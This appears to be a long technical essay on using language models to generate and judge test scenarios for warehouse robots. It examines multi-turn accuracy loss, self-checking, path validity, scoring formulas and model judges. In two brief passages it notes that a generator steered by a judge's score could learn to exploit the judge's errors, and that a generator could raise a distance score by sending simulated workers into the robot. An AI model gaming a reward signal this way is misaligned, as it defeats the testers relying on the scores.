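*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, the model RVSG uses, on spatial reasoning problems. GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning first. When the conversation already contained two wrong answers, its accuracy on a problem had almost no correlation (0.13) with its accuracy on the same problem without them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73. So if GPT-4.1's first configuration sends a worker through a shelf, its skill at reading maps may poorly predict what it does next.

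The best-known measurement, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), concerns a different difficulty, which arises when a model receives its instructions one detail per turn. The study split up complete instructions for six kinds of task in this way. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4o kept 57.9% of its single-turn score and GPT-4.1 kept 61.8%. When the models received the same fragments together in one prompt, they kept 95.1% on average, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then keep that answer. The two reasoning models tested did no better, so the protection that Sinha and colleagues found does not extend to this problem.

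The 39% drop can't be applied directly to RVSG, though. Laban and colleagues also tried a translation task in which each turn added two sentences of a document. GPT-4o and its smaller version showed no drop, because they could complete each turn as a separate subtask. RVSG's stages are partly similar, since the first prompt already contains the building, the route and the requirement, and each later prompt asks for one new product. But these products depend on each other, since a path is only right if it fits the task.

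The feedback rounds are closer to the harmful case. Each simulated run adds information that changes the right answer, and the model has to revise its earlier work with the old versions still in its context. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, mostly older ones, in a similar situation, with a user adding requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, the code lost some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of the tasks.

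*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes Laban and colleagues' explanation. It attributes the loss mainly to the simulated users, who leave a model's wrong guesses uncorrected, and recovers much of it by rewriting their messages. A pipeline has the same problem, because a fixed template never corrects a guess either. If the model's description wrongly assumes that workers may walk through the loading area, the prompt for the paths will not correct it.

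Laban and colleagues suggest starting a new conversation with all the details in one message. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it received the details one by one. Repeating all earlier details at every turn raised the second score only to 65.3, while putting them in a single new prompt raised it to 90.9. RVSG could similarly open a new conversation for each feedback round, with the description, the last configuration and its result. The York system already repeats its four descriptions in every prompt, and its short history limits how many old scenarios the model sees.

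The gain may be small for short workflows. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one model working through all the steps in a single conversation performed about as well as separate agents built on the same model.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

Models differ widely in how well they stay consistent over a long dialogue. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how often models stayed consistent with what a dialogue had established, in a pilot with 40 scenarios. Between turn 20 and turn 50, DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% to 95%, GPT-5.4 from 92.5% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47.5% to 32.5%. RVSG uses 17 prompts per scenario, slightly fewer than the 20 turns at which two of the three models still did well.

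*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models that also read images could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as its state changed. GPT-5's performance was nearly stable, but performance fell by 43.1% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 98.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. A team adding vision to a laptop system like York's would probably have to use a model about the size of these Qwen models. GPT-5 was less stable in the medical dialogues of *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), where its score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though patients' follow-up questions may be harder.

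A newer model can also fail at a stage that another handles easily. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses a staged generator to write test scenarios for AI agents that work with images and software tools. Its developers built the generator with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then reran two of the stages with GPT-5.4 from the same 258 outlines. GPT-5.4's output broke the required format for 80 outlines (31%), while Gemini almost never made this error. A later quality check rejected another 78, leaving 100 usable scenarios. Anyone who moves RVSG or SocRATES to a newer model should therefore repeat the reliability test at each stage before trusting its scenarios.

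## How are impossible or implausible scenarios caught?

A human configuration can go wrong in several ways, and the errors that stop the program are the least worrying because the tester notices them at once. A missing bracket, for example, prevents the run from starting. But if a simulated worker circles the robot for half a minute for no reason, the run finishes normally and may produce the worst violation in the set. A valid test scenario needs five separate properties.

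| Property | Example of a scenario without it | What happens in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | A path includes the waypoint "Q15", but the grid ends at row I | The program finds no such point, and the run cannot start |
| Possible geometry | A worker's path leads through a shelf | The worker walks up to the shelf and may get stuck there |
| Agreement with the description | A packer should take an order to the loading area, but the path leads to the staff exit | The run works but tests a different scene from the one on record |
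| Plausible human behaviour | A worker paces up and down in front of the robot for no reason | The run works, and the robot may fail in a way its developers will dismiss |
| Solvability | Two workers stand side by side in an aisle and leave no room to pass | The run works, and every robot fails to reach its destination |

Solvability matters most for a tester's conclusions, because failing an unsolvable scenario does not reveal a weakness in the robot. Suppose one robot fails 5% of solvable scenarios and another fails 10%. If a tenth of the test set is unsolvable, both robots fail all of that tenth, and their measured failure rates are 14.5% and 19%. The second robot then appears to fail about 1.3 times as often as the first, instead of twice as often.

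Whether a scenario is solvable also depends on the requirement. If two workers block an aisle, the robot cannot finish a delivery on time, but it can still avoid a collision by stopping. The scenario is therefore solvable under PAL's collision requirement but not under its efficiency requirement.

Feedback makes the problem worse, because an unsolvable scenario looks like a very successful test. The York system writes variations of any scenario that the robot fails often enough, so it will always write variations of a layout with no way through. Hodge and colleagues list as a hazard a tile behind obstacles that leave a gap narrower than the robot. They attribute the collisions there to the robot's lack of a rear-facing sensor. That may be right if the robot could have reached the tile another way, but otherwise no sensor would have helped.

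An unsolvable scenario can still be worth running to test a different requirement. When obstacles box in the York robot, it keeps trying until time runs out or it pushes an obstacle out of the way. Failing to arrive isn't the robot's fault, but a better robot would recognise that it was stuck and stop.

### RVSG's model checks its own work

RVSG leaves most of the checking for impossible or implausible scenarios to the model that wrote them. Wu and colleagues give examples of what RVSG's validity check covers, but they don't mention solvability among them.

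Wu and colleagues report no error rate for this check and no run without it. Their reduced version of RVSG lacks only the feedback and the memory, so it doesn't show what the check contributes. All 750 configurations in the experiment went through the check, and even a count of how often the model changed something would have been informative. Wu and colleagues also don't say how many errors their own manual review found, and their advice to have an expert look at the scenarios suggests they don't consider the check sufficient.

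The model's accuracy as a checker can be described by its false acceptance rate, the share of invalid configurations it approves, and its false rejection rate, the share of valid configurations it rejects. To measure these rates, a researcher would collect configurations just before the model checks them. A program would label whether each configuration is geometrically valid, and two people who did not know the model's decision would label whether it is plausible and matches the description. With 200 invalid configurations, a measured false acceptance rate of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 26%, which is precise enough to be useful.

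The researcher would also have to label each configuration again after the check, because RVSG's model rewrites the ones it rejects. The model may make a valid path invalid by rewriting it. It may also detect an error in a path but change the wrong part. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) therefore separately measures the abilities to detect, locate and correct an error.

If natural errors are rare, the researcher can plant some, for example by moving one waypoint so that the path crosses a shelf. The results for planted errors should stay separate, since a model may spot them more easily than its own. The researcher could also submit the same configurations in a new conversation, and to a different model, to test whether a model checks configurations differently when it wrote them itself.

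### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Early research on whether models can correct their own answers was discouraging. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems unless someone told them which answers were wrong, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues argued that many reported successes at self-correction came from impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

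Stav and colleagues' own tests gave more mixed results. They had models answer a question, then review and revise the answer without outside help. On SAT, a puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula holds, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Results were worse on hard reasoning and knowledge questions. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points.

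This is probably because a SAT answer is easy to verify. The model can check whether each part of the formula holds, one at a time. Within one of the reasoning benchmarks, the gains were also larger on the kinds of question that two other models had rated as easier to verify.

A model can check a path through a warehouse one segment at a time if it knows where the shelves are, much as it can check an answer to a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem one condition at a time. There is no such list of conditions for deciding whether a person's behaviour is plausible. I therefore expect RVSG's check to be more useful for paths than for people's behaviour, if the model can read the map.

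*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models can repair an error when told where it is, but cannot find it themselves. When correction succeeds, the model usually has an outside signal, such as the result of running a program. RVSG produces such a signal one step later, since the positions recorded during a run would show a worker standing against a shelf for twenty seconds. However, the model receives those positions in a prompt about making the violation worse, so it may not look for stuck workers.

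The same review describes a "blind spot" in which models are worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors from elsewhere. Hodge and colleagues at York observed something similar, which they call confirmation bias, when Qwen3-Coder criticised scenarios it had written, and they made a different model, Nemotron 3, the critic. This is the developers' own observation, and they give no figures for the bias or the improvement. Still, it counts against RVSG's arrangement, in which the model checks its work in the same conversation that produced it.

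Changing the critic did not solve the problem, because both critic models accepted the scenarios with more than the ten obstacles allowed. A rule about plausible behaviour is much harder to apply than a limit on the number of obstacles.

### Can it read the map?

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes on a square grid and asked them to return the shortest path or report that there was none. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes with a medium amount of reasoning and 15 without any.

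The errors on impossible mazes are the most relevant to a validity check. GPT-5.4 without reasoning reported a path in 25 of the 28 mazes that had none. The test did not include GPT-4.1, the model RVSG uses, but GPT-4.1 also answers without reasoning. If it has the same tendency, it will approve most of the impossible paths it is given. Reasoning helped greatly here too, and GPT-5.5 correctly identified all 14 mazes in an all-impossible group.

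Large grids were still a problem for GPT-5.5, which solved 4 of 10 mazes on 20-by-20 grids, including only one of the seven that had a path. A 20 m by 20 m building needs a grid that large at one-metre spacing. However, warehouses are more open than mazes, and checking a given path is easier than finding the shortest one.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, they copied the picture into a text grid and then searched it step by step. A mistake in the copy made the rest of the search unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes instead of 31 when Rodríguez Salgado gave it the correct text grid in place of the picture. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found a similar gap on 5-by-5 mazes. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of them from a list of which cells connect, and 34% from a visual grid. The most common failure was to head straight for the goal and ignore the walls, which is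 the same mistake the stock checker makes in the worked example. RVSG already has the list of free grid points, because it leaves the others out of the image. It could give the model that list as text with almost no extra work.

*EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment close to the one RVSG needs, using a newer model. It showed models photograph-like views of rooms with numbered points on the floor and asked for a route. GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models. Zhao and colleagues then took its routes for 50 questions and asked it, separately, whether a direct move between each pair of neighbouring points was possible. It correctly approved 308 of 318 legal moves but recognised only 21 of 59 illegal ones, a false rejection rate of 3% and a false acceptance rate of 64%.

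A check like that removed few errors when GPT-6 Astra did it. Of the 377 moves, 16% were illegal, and so were 11% of the 346 it approved. People did much better on a related task with the same kind of image, where four participants recognised 84% of invalid paths. RVSG's model may miss fewer errors than GPT-6 Astra did, because clearance is easier to judge on a map from above than in a view from eye level.

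Even a few missed errors can matter, because RVSG keeps the configuration with the worst violation out of every five. If 5% of configurations contain an impossible path and the check misses 64% of those, then 3.2% of all configurations are invalid but pass the check. A group of five has a 15% chance (1 − 0.968⁵) of containing at least one of these. If the invalid configuration always produces the worst violation in its group, about 22 of RVSG's 150 finished scenarios would be invalid. The 5% is only an assumption, and many impossible paths will keep the worker away from the robot, making them unlikely to produce the worst violation.

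Models can also report obstacles that do not exist. *CapNav* (2026) sorted the errors in 1,500 answers about indoor routes and found 418 answers with imaginary obstacles, such as closed doors. A checker that makes this mistake will reject good scenarios, and it may reject the tight passages that a tester most wants. In another 191 answers, the model made the opposite mistake and overlooked narrow doors and other places where the robot would not fit. The most common error, found in 659 answers, was a route that connected places that were not next to each other or had the wrong start or end.

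One response is to stop asking the model for exact paths. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) found that routes drawn directly by vision-language models often cut across unsafe ground. In its system, the model identifies paths, grass and water and rates how risky each is, and a search algorithm then plans the route. RVSG could let the model choose the places a worker visits and have a program fill in the waypoints between them. The model would lose some control over where the worker crosses the robot's route, unless it could add a few waypoints of its own.

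### What a program can check

Schema validation is the simplest check. A schema lists the fields that a file must contain and the type of value in each. The York system uses Pydantic, a Python library, for this. Its published schema requires a list of obstacles, each with numbers for position and size, but sets no limit on how many there are or how large they can be. That explains how eleven or more could pass. In a current version of Pydantic, the count that Hodge and colleagues recommend takes one line:

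```
obstacles: List[Obstacle] = Field(max_length=10)
```

A similar line would keep sizes between 1 and 3. Pydantic ignores unknown fields by default, so if the model writes "scale" instead of "scaleX", the obstacle silently gets the default size of 1.

When the program finds too many obstacles, Hodge and colleagues suggest either generating a new scenario or keeping ten randomly chosen obstacles. Generating a new scenario seems safer. If the description includes a wall of obstacles across the direct route, random removal would leave gaps in the wall, and the scenario would no longer match its description.

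Checks in code can contain errors too. Another version of the York schema, in the paper's appendix, defines a tile's fields as "oneHotID" and "relativePos" but then requires "value" and "index". A strict validator using this schema would reject every correct scenario. Testers should therefore try a validator on a few scenarios they know are good.

SocRATES also checks the paths. If its scene graph connects the packing desk to the loading area only through the main aisle, a path that jumps straight from the desk to the loading area is broken, and the program asks the model again. Marpally and colleagues describe such jumps as a common error, and *CapNav* found the same. If 30% of answers were broken and each attempt were independent, fewer than 3% of paths would still be broken after three attempts.

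The check cannot verify that a connected path makes sense. Marpally and colleagues leave that judgment to the user for now, but plan to add a module that checks whether the scenario matches the user's request.

On a grid like RVSG's, a program can test each segment of a path directly. The stock checker's first path ran from F7 to B7. The shelf covers all three points in between (E7, D7 and C7), so the program rejects the segment and can name the blocked points in its next prompt to the model. This tells the model where the error is, which it has trouble finding by itself. For a diagonal segment, the program would test positions along the line, perhaps every 10 cm.

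Checking whether a scenario is solvable requires searching for a route the robot can take. In the invented example below, each cell is 0.5 m wide, about the width of PAL's robot. The robot starts at C1 and has to reach C7. A shelf divides the room, with a gap two cells wide, and a worker, marked "w", stands in one of those two cells.

```
     1   2   3   4   5   6   7
A    2   3   4   #   8   9  10
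B    1   2   3   #   7   8   9
C    0   1   2   w   6   7   8
D    1   2   3   4   5   6   7
E    2   3   4   #   6   7   8
```

The program writes 0 in the starting cell, 1 in each free neighbouring cell, 2 in their free neighbours, and so on. This is breadth-first search, and the number in each cell is the length of the shortest route to it. The destination gets an 8, so there is a route of eight steps, or 4 m. If a second worker stands at D4, the numbers fill only the 15 cells to the left of the shelf, and the highest is 4. The destination never gets a number, which proves that no route exists while both workers stay where they are.

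The search also has to account for any distance the robot must keep from people. In D4, the robot would fill the whole cell and brush against the worker in C4. If the required distance is 0.45 m, the program has to block D4 as well, and a single worker is then enough to make the scenario unsolvable. Zhao and colleagues accounted for their robot's size in a similar way, by widening every obstacle by 0.30 m, the robot's radius.

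People usually move, so the program has to search through time as well as space. Suppose the robot covers one cell per second and both workers leave the gap after ten seconds. The robot can wait at C3, enter C4 at the tenth second and arrive at the thirteenth. The scenario is solvable if the requirement allows 15 seconds and unsolvable if it allows 10. For a 30-second run, the program has to check only 35 × 30 = 1,050 combinations of cell and time.

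This answer is exact only if the people's movements are fixed in advance. In HuNavSim, people react to the robot, so a different route would change where they go. A successful run by any robot is the surest proof that a scenario can be solved. In the York scenario with the lowest reward, 15 of 50 runs timed out and 7 ended at a wrong tile, so the robot completed the task in the other 28. But there were also 89 collisions, so the robot may have pushed its way through. The scenario with the third-lowest reward is clearer. It had 36 completed runs and only 6 collisions, so at least 30 runs must have succeeded without a collision.

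If the robot fails every run, the scenario may be unsolvable or the robot may have a serious weakness. A tester who discards all such scenarios will lose the most important findings. Testing the scenario with a second robot that uses different navigation software, or with a planner given everyone's walking paths in advance, can help distinguish these cases.

A program can partly check whether a scenario matches its description. RVSG's tasks name labelled areas, so it is easy to test whether the packer's path visits the packing desk and ends at the loading area. Plausible human behaviour is the only one of the five properties that a program cannot assess. Code can rule out a walking speed of 4 m/s, but it cannot determine whether the packer behaves as a real packer would.

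### Who judges whether people would behave like that?

A language model could in principle catch unrealistic scenarios. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this for traffic in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*. They took driving scenarios from a dataset with strict constraints on realism, made small changes to values such as a car's position, and asked three models whether the results were realistic. GPT-5 judged 61% of them realistic, Mistral Small 3.2 74%, and Llama 4 Maverick 80%.

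GPT-5 rejected 39% of the scenarios labeled realistic. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the label came from the dataset's constraints and not from people who had looked at each scenario. The test also included no scenarios known to be unrealistic, so it measures only false rejections, and a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

*PHMForge* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.0 rated 30 scenarios for testing AI agents on industrial maintenance, and systematically rated them more realistic than human experts did. Its agreement with the experts on realism was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model may thus be too strict with one kind of scenario and too lenient with another. Before relying on a model to judge warehouse scenes, a tester would have to compare its ratings with people's ratings of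 such scenes, including some implausible ones.

Using the judge's score to steer the generator, as Wu and colleagues propose for driving, would be even riskier, because the generator would learn to produce scenarios that the judge wrongly accepts. Using the score only to choose which scenarios a person reviews first would avoid this.

Agreement between human reviewers is hard to interpret when they pass nearly all the scenarios. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently reviewed 160 generated scenarios for testing software agents and agreed on whether 147 of them (91.9%) should pass. If each reviewer had passed about 95% at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance. For agreement to mean much, the sample needs a fair number of invalid scenarios, and the measure of agreement needs to correct for chance.

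Reviewers can see some problems far more easily in a recording than in a JSON file. The program did not flag the waypoints for SocRATES's group of warehouse employees, and the problem was how the people stood together. With runs of about 24 seconds, RVSG's 150 finished scenarios would take about an hour to watch, and all 750 configurations about five hours. A tester could have a program reject impossible paths, then watch only the winner of each group of five before it enters the scenario memory.

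## How is it decided that the robot has failed?

Suppose the robot in the worked example meets the packer at the end of the shelf, brakes hard and stops 30 cm away. Nobody gets hurt, and the robot reaches its destination four seconds late. One tester might call this a dangerous near miss, and another a good emergency stop. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a test passed or failed, which can be a rule, a program, a model or a person. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one that gives the right answer.

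The oracle, the check that decides whether a test has passed, is simple for a program that sorts a list, because anyone can see whether the output is in order. Judging a robot is harder, because it can cross a warehouse in many acceptable ways, some better than others. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) notes that robot testers commonly rely on formulas that fit a single task and return only pass or fail. Someone usually has to watch the robot to judge how well it did the task, which takes time, and different observers give different answers. RVSG instead computes a number from each run, using a different formula for each of PAL's three requirements.

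### The distance score

For collision avoidance, the number is the robot's mean distance to the nearest object, which Wu and colleagues call DTO:

$$\text{DTO} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\min_{i=1}^{n}\,\lVert \mathbf{p}^{t}_{\text{robot}} - \mathbf{p}^{t}_{o_i}\rVert$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps in the run, $n$ is the number of objects, and each $\mathbf{p}$ is a position. A lower score counts as a worse violation.

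As in the worked example, a brief moment of danger may barely change the average distance. If the robot is 3 m from the nearest person for 95 time steps and 0.1 m away for 5, its mean distance is (95 × 3 + 5 × 0.1) / 100 = 2.855 m. If, in a second run, a worker walks beside the robot at a constant 1 m, the mean is 1 m. RVSG would keep the second run as the worse violation, although only the first came close to a collision.

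HuNavSim can compute more suitable measures. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues list the minimum distance to any person and the share of time the robot spends in someone's intimate space, alongside the average. The table gives both measures for the two runs above and for a third in which the robot stands still.

| Run of 100 steps | Mean distance | Minimum distance | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
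| Robot is 3 m from a worker for 95 steps and 0.1 m away for 5 | 2.855 m | 0.1 m | 5% |
| Worker walks beside the robot at 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 0% |
| Robot stands still, 3 m from a worker for 90 steps, then the worker leans on it for 10 | 2.7 m | 0 m | 10% |

The minimum distance and the time within 0.45 m both put the first two runs in the right order. But they rate the third run as the most dangerous, even though the robot did nothing wrong.

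Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues added a way to start and stop measurements during a run. Using it to measure only the encounter would help the average a little. If only the ten steps around the near miss were measured, five at 3 m and five at 0.1 m, the first run's mean would fall to 1.55 m. That is above the harmless run's 1 m, so the harmless run would still score worse.

PAL's requirement covers all objects, but the results suggest that RVSG's program measured distance only to people. The fourth route passes close to shelves and boxes, yet the reduced version of RVSG recorded a mean distance of 3.4 m there. If the program ignores shelves, a robot that scrapes one while avoiding a worker will score better than a robot that passes close to the worker without touching anything.

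The meaning of a distance also depends on which points the program measures between. The formula uses positions, and the sample settings in *hunav sim*, HuNavSim's code repository, give each person a radius of 0.4 m. PAL's robot is 50 cm wide, so its side would touch such a person when their centres are 0.65 m apart. A distance of 0.5 m would therefore be a gap if measured between outlines, but an overlap if measured between centres. RVSG's mean distance on one route was only 0.39 m. The program probably measured between outlines, because otherwise the robot would have overlapped with people for much of the drive.

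### Jerk and travel time

For stability, RVSG uses jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A bus passenger feels high jerk when the driver suddenly brakes. Wu and colleagues give a formula equivalent to this one, in which $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the robot's acceleration at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps:

$$\text{Jerk} = \frac{1}{(T-1)\,\Delta t}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\mathbf{a}_{i+1}-\mathbf{a}_i\right)$$

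The printed formula does not measure abrupt movement, because increases and decreases in acceleration cancel out. Take a robot whose acceleration is 0, 2, −2 and 0 m/s² at four successive steps. The differences are 2, −4 and 2, which add up to zero. A robot that lurches forward and then brakes hard gets the same score as one that never moves. In any run, all the accelerations cancel except the first and the last:

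$$\text{Jerk} = \frac{\mathbf{a}_T-\mathbf{a}_1}{(T-1)\,\Delta t}$$

Using the absolute value of each difference would solve this. The absolute values in the example add up to 8, so with one-second steps the mean jerk would be 2.67 m/s³.

The published scores can't have come from the printed formula. The lowest mean jerk in the main comparison is 0.613, for runs that averaged 21.6 seconds. Under the formula, the robot's last acceleration would have to exceed its first by about 13 m/s², more than the acceleration of a falling object. The program probably used unsigned differences, in which case the error is only in the paper, but anyone who rebuilds RVSG from the paper would still get a useless stability score.

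Even with the signs corrected, jerk only loosely measures whether a robot meets PAL's requirement to keep control despite external forces and loads. A robot that stops abruptly to avoid hitting a worker has high jerk but may be fully under control. A robot can also lose control of its load with hardly any jerk, if the load slides off slowly.

The efficiency score is the time from the start of the drive to the arrival:

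$$\text{TRG} = t_{\text{goal}} - t_{\text{start}}$$

This formula gives no value for the worst possible result, a robot that never arrives. A tester has to add a rule for that case, such as a time limit that also serves as the score.

The time score also conflicts with safety. PAL requires the robot to minimise delays "while maintaining safety and stability", so a robot that waits three seconds for a worker to pass meets this requirement. But it scores worse than a robot that makes the worker jump aside. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with another of their measures, the number of seconds the robot stands still. When they replayed the scenarios, they found that some of the long pauses were appropriate, safe waiting.

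### Who ran into whom?

A worker who leans on a stationary robot lowers its distance score, even though the robot didn't cause the contact. To distinguish such cases, HuNavSim keeps separate counts of the times the robot hits a person and the times a person hits the robot. Wu and colleagues report the first count, which they call RPC. A program uses the positions, orientations and velocities of both parties to detect a collision and work out which one initiated it.

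RVSG uses this collision count only to evaluate finished scenarios, not in its feedback loop. A model guided by the distance score can therefore improve that score by sending workers into the robot, and the collision count shows only afterwards that the robot was not to blame.

The collision count can be misleading. If the robot cuts across a worker's path and stops just before contact, only the worker is moving when they collide, so a rule based on velocity could attribute the collision to the worker. The count also depends on how the program treats lasting contact. Wu and colleagues report an average of 8 robot-on-person collisions on one route, in a warehouse where drives last 20 to 30 seconds. That is a lot of separate accidents for such short drives, so the program may have counted some long contacts several times.

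Counting collisions also misses a robot that never hits anyone because people get out of its way. In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, Wenzel and Probst (2025) consider a robot and a person approaching each other head-on. They found that no common measure captures whether both give way or one stays on course and forces the other to evade, and they propose new measures to do so, including one for responsibility. This matters for RVSG because "regular" people in HuNavSim step around the robot, so a pushy robot could finish a test with no collisions and a good travel time.

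### From a score to a verdict

None of RVSG's three scores has a threshold for what counts as a violation. If five configurations have mean distances of 3.4, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 m, RVSG keeps the last one as the worst violation, even if the robot stayed well clear of everyone throughout. The scores can rank scenarios and show whether one generator brings people closer to the robot than another does, but not how many scenarios violated the requirement.

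The York system does have such a limit, since its fixed rule says how many failed runs or collisions are too many. Another way is to derive the limit from the robot's physical properties. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, did this for the TurtleBot 4, a small research robot that also uses Nav2. A robot that moves at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

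$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The TurtleBot's maximum speed is 0.5 m/s and its maximum deceleration is 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.05 m. Pasch and colleagues added this to the robot's radius of 0.15 m and the radius of the obstacle. A run fails if the robot's distance from any obstacle ever drops below the total.

The limit depends heavily on speed. PAL's robot can drive at 1.5 m/s, three times as fast as the TurtleBot, so with the same brakes it would need nine times the braking distance, or 0.45 m. Reaction time adds to this. If the TurtleBot takes 0.2 seconds to react, it travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake, which is twice its braking distance.

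The obstacle's shape also affects which passes count as failures. The obstacles in this test were cubes, and Pasch and colleagues used the distance from the centre to a corner as the radius. For a cube 0.8 m wide, that is 0.57 m on the floor plan, which makes the limit 0.77 m. A robot passing the middle of a flat side can therefore fail with 22 cm of clearance, while at a corner it may come within 5 cm without failing. Some of the recorded safety failures may have been passes at a fairly comfortable distance. This is easy to notice and correct because the rule is explicit.

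### Why one run is not enough

The same scenario can end differently each time it is run. Sensor noise and small differences in timing may affect whether the robot reaches the corner just before the packer or just after. If the robot fails in 30% of runs, a tester who runs the scenario once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A single run can also make a scenario look worse than it is, and RVSG makes this more likely by selecting the configuration with the worst result. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of failing in each of five equally difficult configurations. If each is run once, the chance of at least one failure is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). RVSG would then keep a configuration that the robot failed as the worst, although the robot would pass it four times out of five. Wu and colleagues repeated the best and worst scenarios 30 times, which guards against this. The other eight scenarios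 in each set of ten are scored on the single run that led RVSG to choose the configuration.

Pasch and colleagues generated 5,480 configurations, varying the map, route, obstacles, sensor noise and navigation software settings, and planned to run each one 20 times. This came to more than 100,000 runs and 1,800 hours of simulated driving, which a cloud cluster with up to 1,920 processors finished in about seven hours.

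They chose 20 because of the precision it gives. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of the success rate measured over $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 20 runs, the standard error of the success rate is at most 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval is no wider than about ±0.22. This is narrow enough to distinguish a configuration in which the robot nearly always fails from one in which it nearly always succeeds, but not a success rate of 50% from one of 60%.

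| Test | Configurations | A run fails if | Failed runs | Share of failures from configurations that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,872 | The robot comes too close to an obstacle | 10,065 of 25,966 (39%) | 94% |
| Robustness to poor sensor data | 1,792 | The robot's errors about its own position add up to more than 0.3 m | 5,409 of 31,450 (17%) | 33% |
| Performance | 1,816 | The robot strays too far from a reference path | 609 of 32,323 (2%) | 35% |

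Nearly all the safety failures were systematic. They occurred with many obstacles, or with a cube that suddenly appeared one or two metres ahead of the robot. A single run would have exposed most of them. With dropped sensor messages and added noise, two thirds of the failures came from configurations in which the robot sometimes succeeded, so a single run would often have been misleading. Pasch and colleagues did not test scenarios with walking people, but these are probably closer to the scenarios with dropped messages and noise, because whether an encounter happens depends on timing.

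The failure rate for performance is low partly because the limit is generous. The permitted deviation is the path length multiplied by the robot's radius. A robot with a radius of 0.15 m could be off by 3 m on average (as a root mean square) on a 20 m path and still pass.

The safety test should have produced 37,440 runs, but only 25,966 appear in the results. Pasch and colleagues excluded startup failures, in which the robot crashed or stopped before it moved, and this probably explains most of the gap. An oracle therefore needs a rule for which runs count. The exclusions also affect the label "systematic". Pasch and colleagues attribute 9,463 of the safety failures to configurations that failed all 20 runs, but 9,463 is not a multiple of 20, so some of these configurations must have had fewer valid runs. Failing every run is strong evidence of a systematic problem when there are 20 runs,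 but not when there are only two.

Repeating a test also doesn't distinguish a serious bug from an unsolvable scenario, since the robot fails every time in both cases. Pasch and colleagues made sure each route was passable on the empty map but placed the obstacles afterwards. A cube in a corridor could leave enough room for the robot to drive past but not enough to keep the required distance.

### Can a model be the judge?

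Some judgments are hard to write as a formula, such as whether a robot that paused was waiting politely or stuck. A person can often tell from a video, and a VLM might be able to as well. Saurabh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RVSG, tested this on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) policies. These policies are learned controllers that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

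The test set had 1,032 videos of four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another one, putting it in a container and putting it on a surface. Half of the videos for each task showed a success and half a failure. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, received the frames in order with the instruction and had to answer "successful" or "failure". The researchers repeated the test ten times. In a pilot, four open models classified every video as a success.

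In the table, precision is the share of videos the model labelled successful that really were, and recall is the share of real successes that the model labelled successful. The last column, which follows from these two, gives the share of failures that the model labelled successful.

| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | Failures passed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Move near | 0.844 | 0.251 | 5% |
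| GPT-4.1 | Pick up | 0.775 | 0.541 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | Put in | 0.980 | 0.739 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Put on | 0.959 | 0.746 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Move near | 0.561 | 0.730 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pick up | 0.609 | 0.836 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put in | 0.782 | 0.651 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put on | 0.674 | 0.869 | 42% |

The worst mistake a tester can make is to pass a robot that failed. GPT-4.1 rarely made this mistake, but it rejected many successful runs, including three quarters of those in which the robot moved one object near another. Gemini missed more than half of the failures on two of the tasks.

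A strict judge creates a lot of review work when failures are rare. Suppose a robot attempts to pick up an object 1,000 times and fails 50 times. At the rates in the table, GPT-4.1 would flag about 42 of the failures but also wrongly flag 436 successes. Someone would have to review 478 videos, of which about one in eleven shows a real failure. Gemini would flag fewer successes but miss 27 of the 50 failures.

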